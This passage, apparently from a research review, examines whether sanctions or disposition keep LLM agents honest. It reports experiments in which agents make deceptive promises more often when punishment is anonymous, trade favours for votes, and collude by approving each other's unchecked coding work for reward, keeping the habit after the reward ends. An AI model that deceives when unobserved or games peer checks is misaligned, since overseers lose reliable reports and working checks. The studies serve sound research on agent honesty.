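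A group can also punish conduct whether or not anyone made a promise. Seyedin and colleagues credit the manager's power to punish with raising Grok's cooperation from 16% to 100%. But the threat of punishment may have added little, because agents under a manager could also talk, and talk alone raised Grok's cooperation to about 95%. Qwen cooperated in 62% of rounds with talk alone and in 56% to 76% with talk and a manager, depending on how the group chose the manager.

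### Threats that serve the punisher

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a firm cuts prices at a loss when a new competitor enters one of its markets, so that later competitors will think it enjoys price wars. The competitor it punishes has broken no agreement, so a reputation for punishing can protect a monopoly as well as enforce agreements.

An agent that can report others can also demand payment for staying silent. If a false report succeeds with probability e and brings a fine F, the victim expects to lose e × F and would rather pay any smaller sum. If cheating gains 1 point and reports catch one cheat in four, the fine has to be 4 to cancel the gain. If one false report in four also succeeds, the extortioner can demand up to 1 point, as much as it could gain by cheating. If reports instead catch 90% of cheats and only 10% of false reports succeed, a fine of about 1.1 is enough, and the extortioner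 can demand only about 0.1. Better evidence therefore reduces both cheating and extortion, while a larger fine deters cheating but makes extortion more profitable.

*Guardrails Between Agents* tested false reports on a larger scale. The researchers split the town's agents among three organisations, one of which, the host, kept the log and judged every report. They programmed the host to erase its own agents' crimes and accuse innocent agents from the other two. The host upheld all 55 of its false reports and none of the 42 complaints that agents filed. When the other organisations had to confirm each report from their own records, none of the 55 succeeded. This result follows from the design, since an honest organisation always had the deciding say. Two of the researchers had also created the protocol being tested.

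The agents did little to protect themselves from the dishonest host. None proposed to expel an agent of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it. Reporting was also risky under an honest judge. In the study where Anchor received 54 sanctions, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

Paying someone to punish can also encourage candidates to trade favours for votes. When Seyedin and colleagues gave the elected manager a salary, three models that had never offered private deals for votes began to do so, and five of the six models now traded favours. Only Claude warned others about punishment in private messages, and it did so only while campaigning for the job. Only 18% of the deals the researchers could trace went through as agreed.

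### Does honesty outlast the punishment?

An agent penalised for every lie during training may learn not to lie, or it may learn to avoid lying only when someone can check. Both earn the same reward during training, so the agent's good behaviour there doesn't show which it has learned. A direct test would be to train agents to keep promises under sanctions, then remove the sanctions, change the partner or announce a last round. No such experiment appears to have been published.

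The closest study is about a bad habit and uses memory instead of training. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's coding work. A rule required each agent to read the complete log before approving its partner's work, but the log never fitted into the messages they could send. Approving the work anyway usually earned a reward. Once a pair had twice broken the rule by approving each other's work, Cahyono saved its history and continued from that point under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents kept breaking the rule.

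| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each breach costs 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Each breach costs 10 points, and a message names the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

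Agents that had learned to approve unchecked work because of a reward kept doing so after the reward stopped. When a new agent also replaced one member of the pair, the remaining agent still approved unchecked work in 56% to 99% of its decisions, while the new agent never did.

A habit of honesty might persist in the same way, but two of Cahyono's results suggest caution. First, the habit disappeared when the agents lost their memory, so an agent that starts each negotiation with no memory of earlier ones would not carry it over. Second, compliance was easier to undo than violation. Agents that had mostly followed the strict rule began approving work almost at once when a new rule allowed them to rely on summaries. This comparison is limited because these agents were obeying a new instruction rather than reacting to the loss of an incentive.

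Other experiments weaken the threat without removing it. Seyedin and colleagues varied who could see the manager's punishments. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok made no deceptive promises when everyone could see them. When punishment was anonymous and only its target noticed the loss, their rates of deceptive promises rose to 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% respectively. DeepSeek's rate stayed at zero, and Qwen's stayed above 21%. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that honesty in these models is more like a strategic equilibrium than a fixed trait. The changes are too small to support such a broad claim, since each condition had at most five runs and the paper gives no margins of error. In Yang and colleagues' marketplace, which tested false advertising, merchants went back to inventing claims once their reputations recovered and the warning no longer appeared in their prompts.

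A model's honesty in one game may not carry over to another, even when neither game has sanctions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three models write a private plan, announce an action and then act, over ten rounds of six games. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90% of the deviations were already in the private plan. Their earlier study of assigned promises had suggested that models break their word mostly without reflection, but that may not hold when models plan first and write their own announcements.

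### Incentives or character?

The case for incentives is that they can work on selfish agents. A company can train its own agent to be honest, but it can't inspect how the other party's agent was trained, and that agent's owner may have told it to win by any means. For this reason, *Guardrails Between Agents* argues for enforcement at the point where agents interact. Honest agents need protection too. In *When Agents Lie*, some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as non-binding. The resulting earnings gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

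An honest disposition can keep an agent honest where enforcement fails, such as in the last round, with a partner too weak to punish it, or when nobody is watching. Incentives also depend on dispositions, because a fine deters only an agent that cares about losing money.

In the example of the seller and the twenty buyers, if no seller is honest by disposition, nobody pays and the selfish seller has no reputation to protect. A 10% chance that the seller is honest is enough to make a selfish one deliver sixteen times. If the chance is above half, every buyer pays and the selfish seller cheats only the last buyer. A few agents that would be honest without any incentive can therefore give the others a reason to behave honestly for most of the game.

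An honest disposition may not survive further training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues made a model less honest by rewarding it for negotiating better prices, without asking it to lie. A developer that wants an honest negotiator would therefore have to test it again after each round of such training, including in deals where it would gain from lying and nobody would find out.
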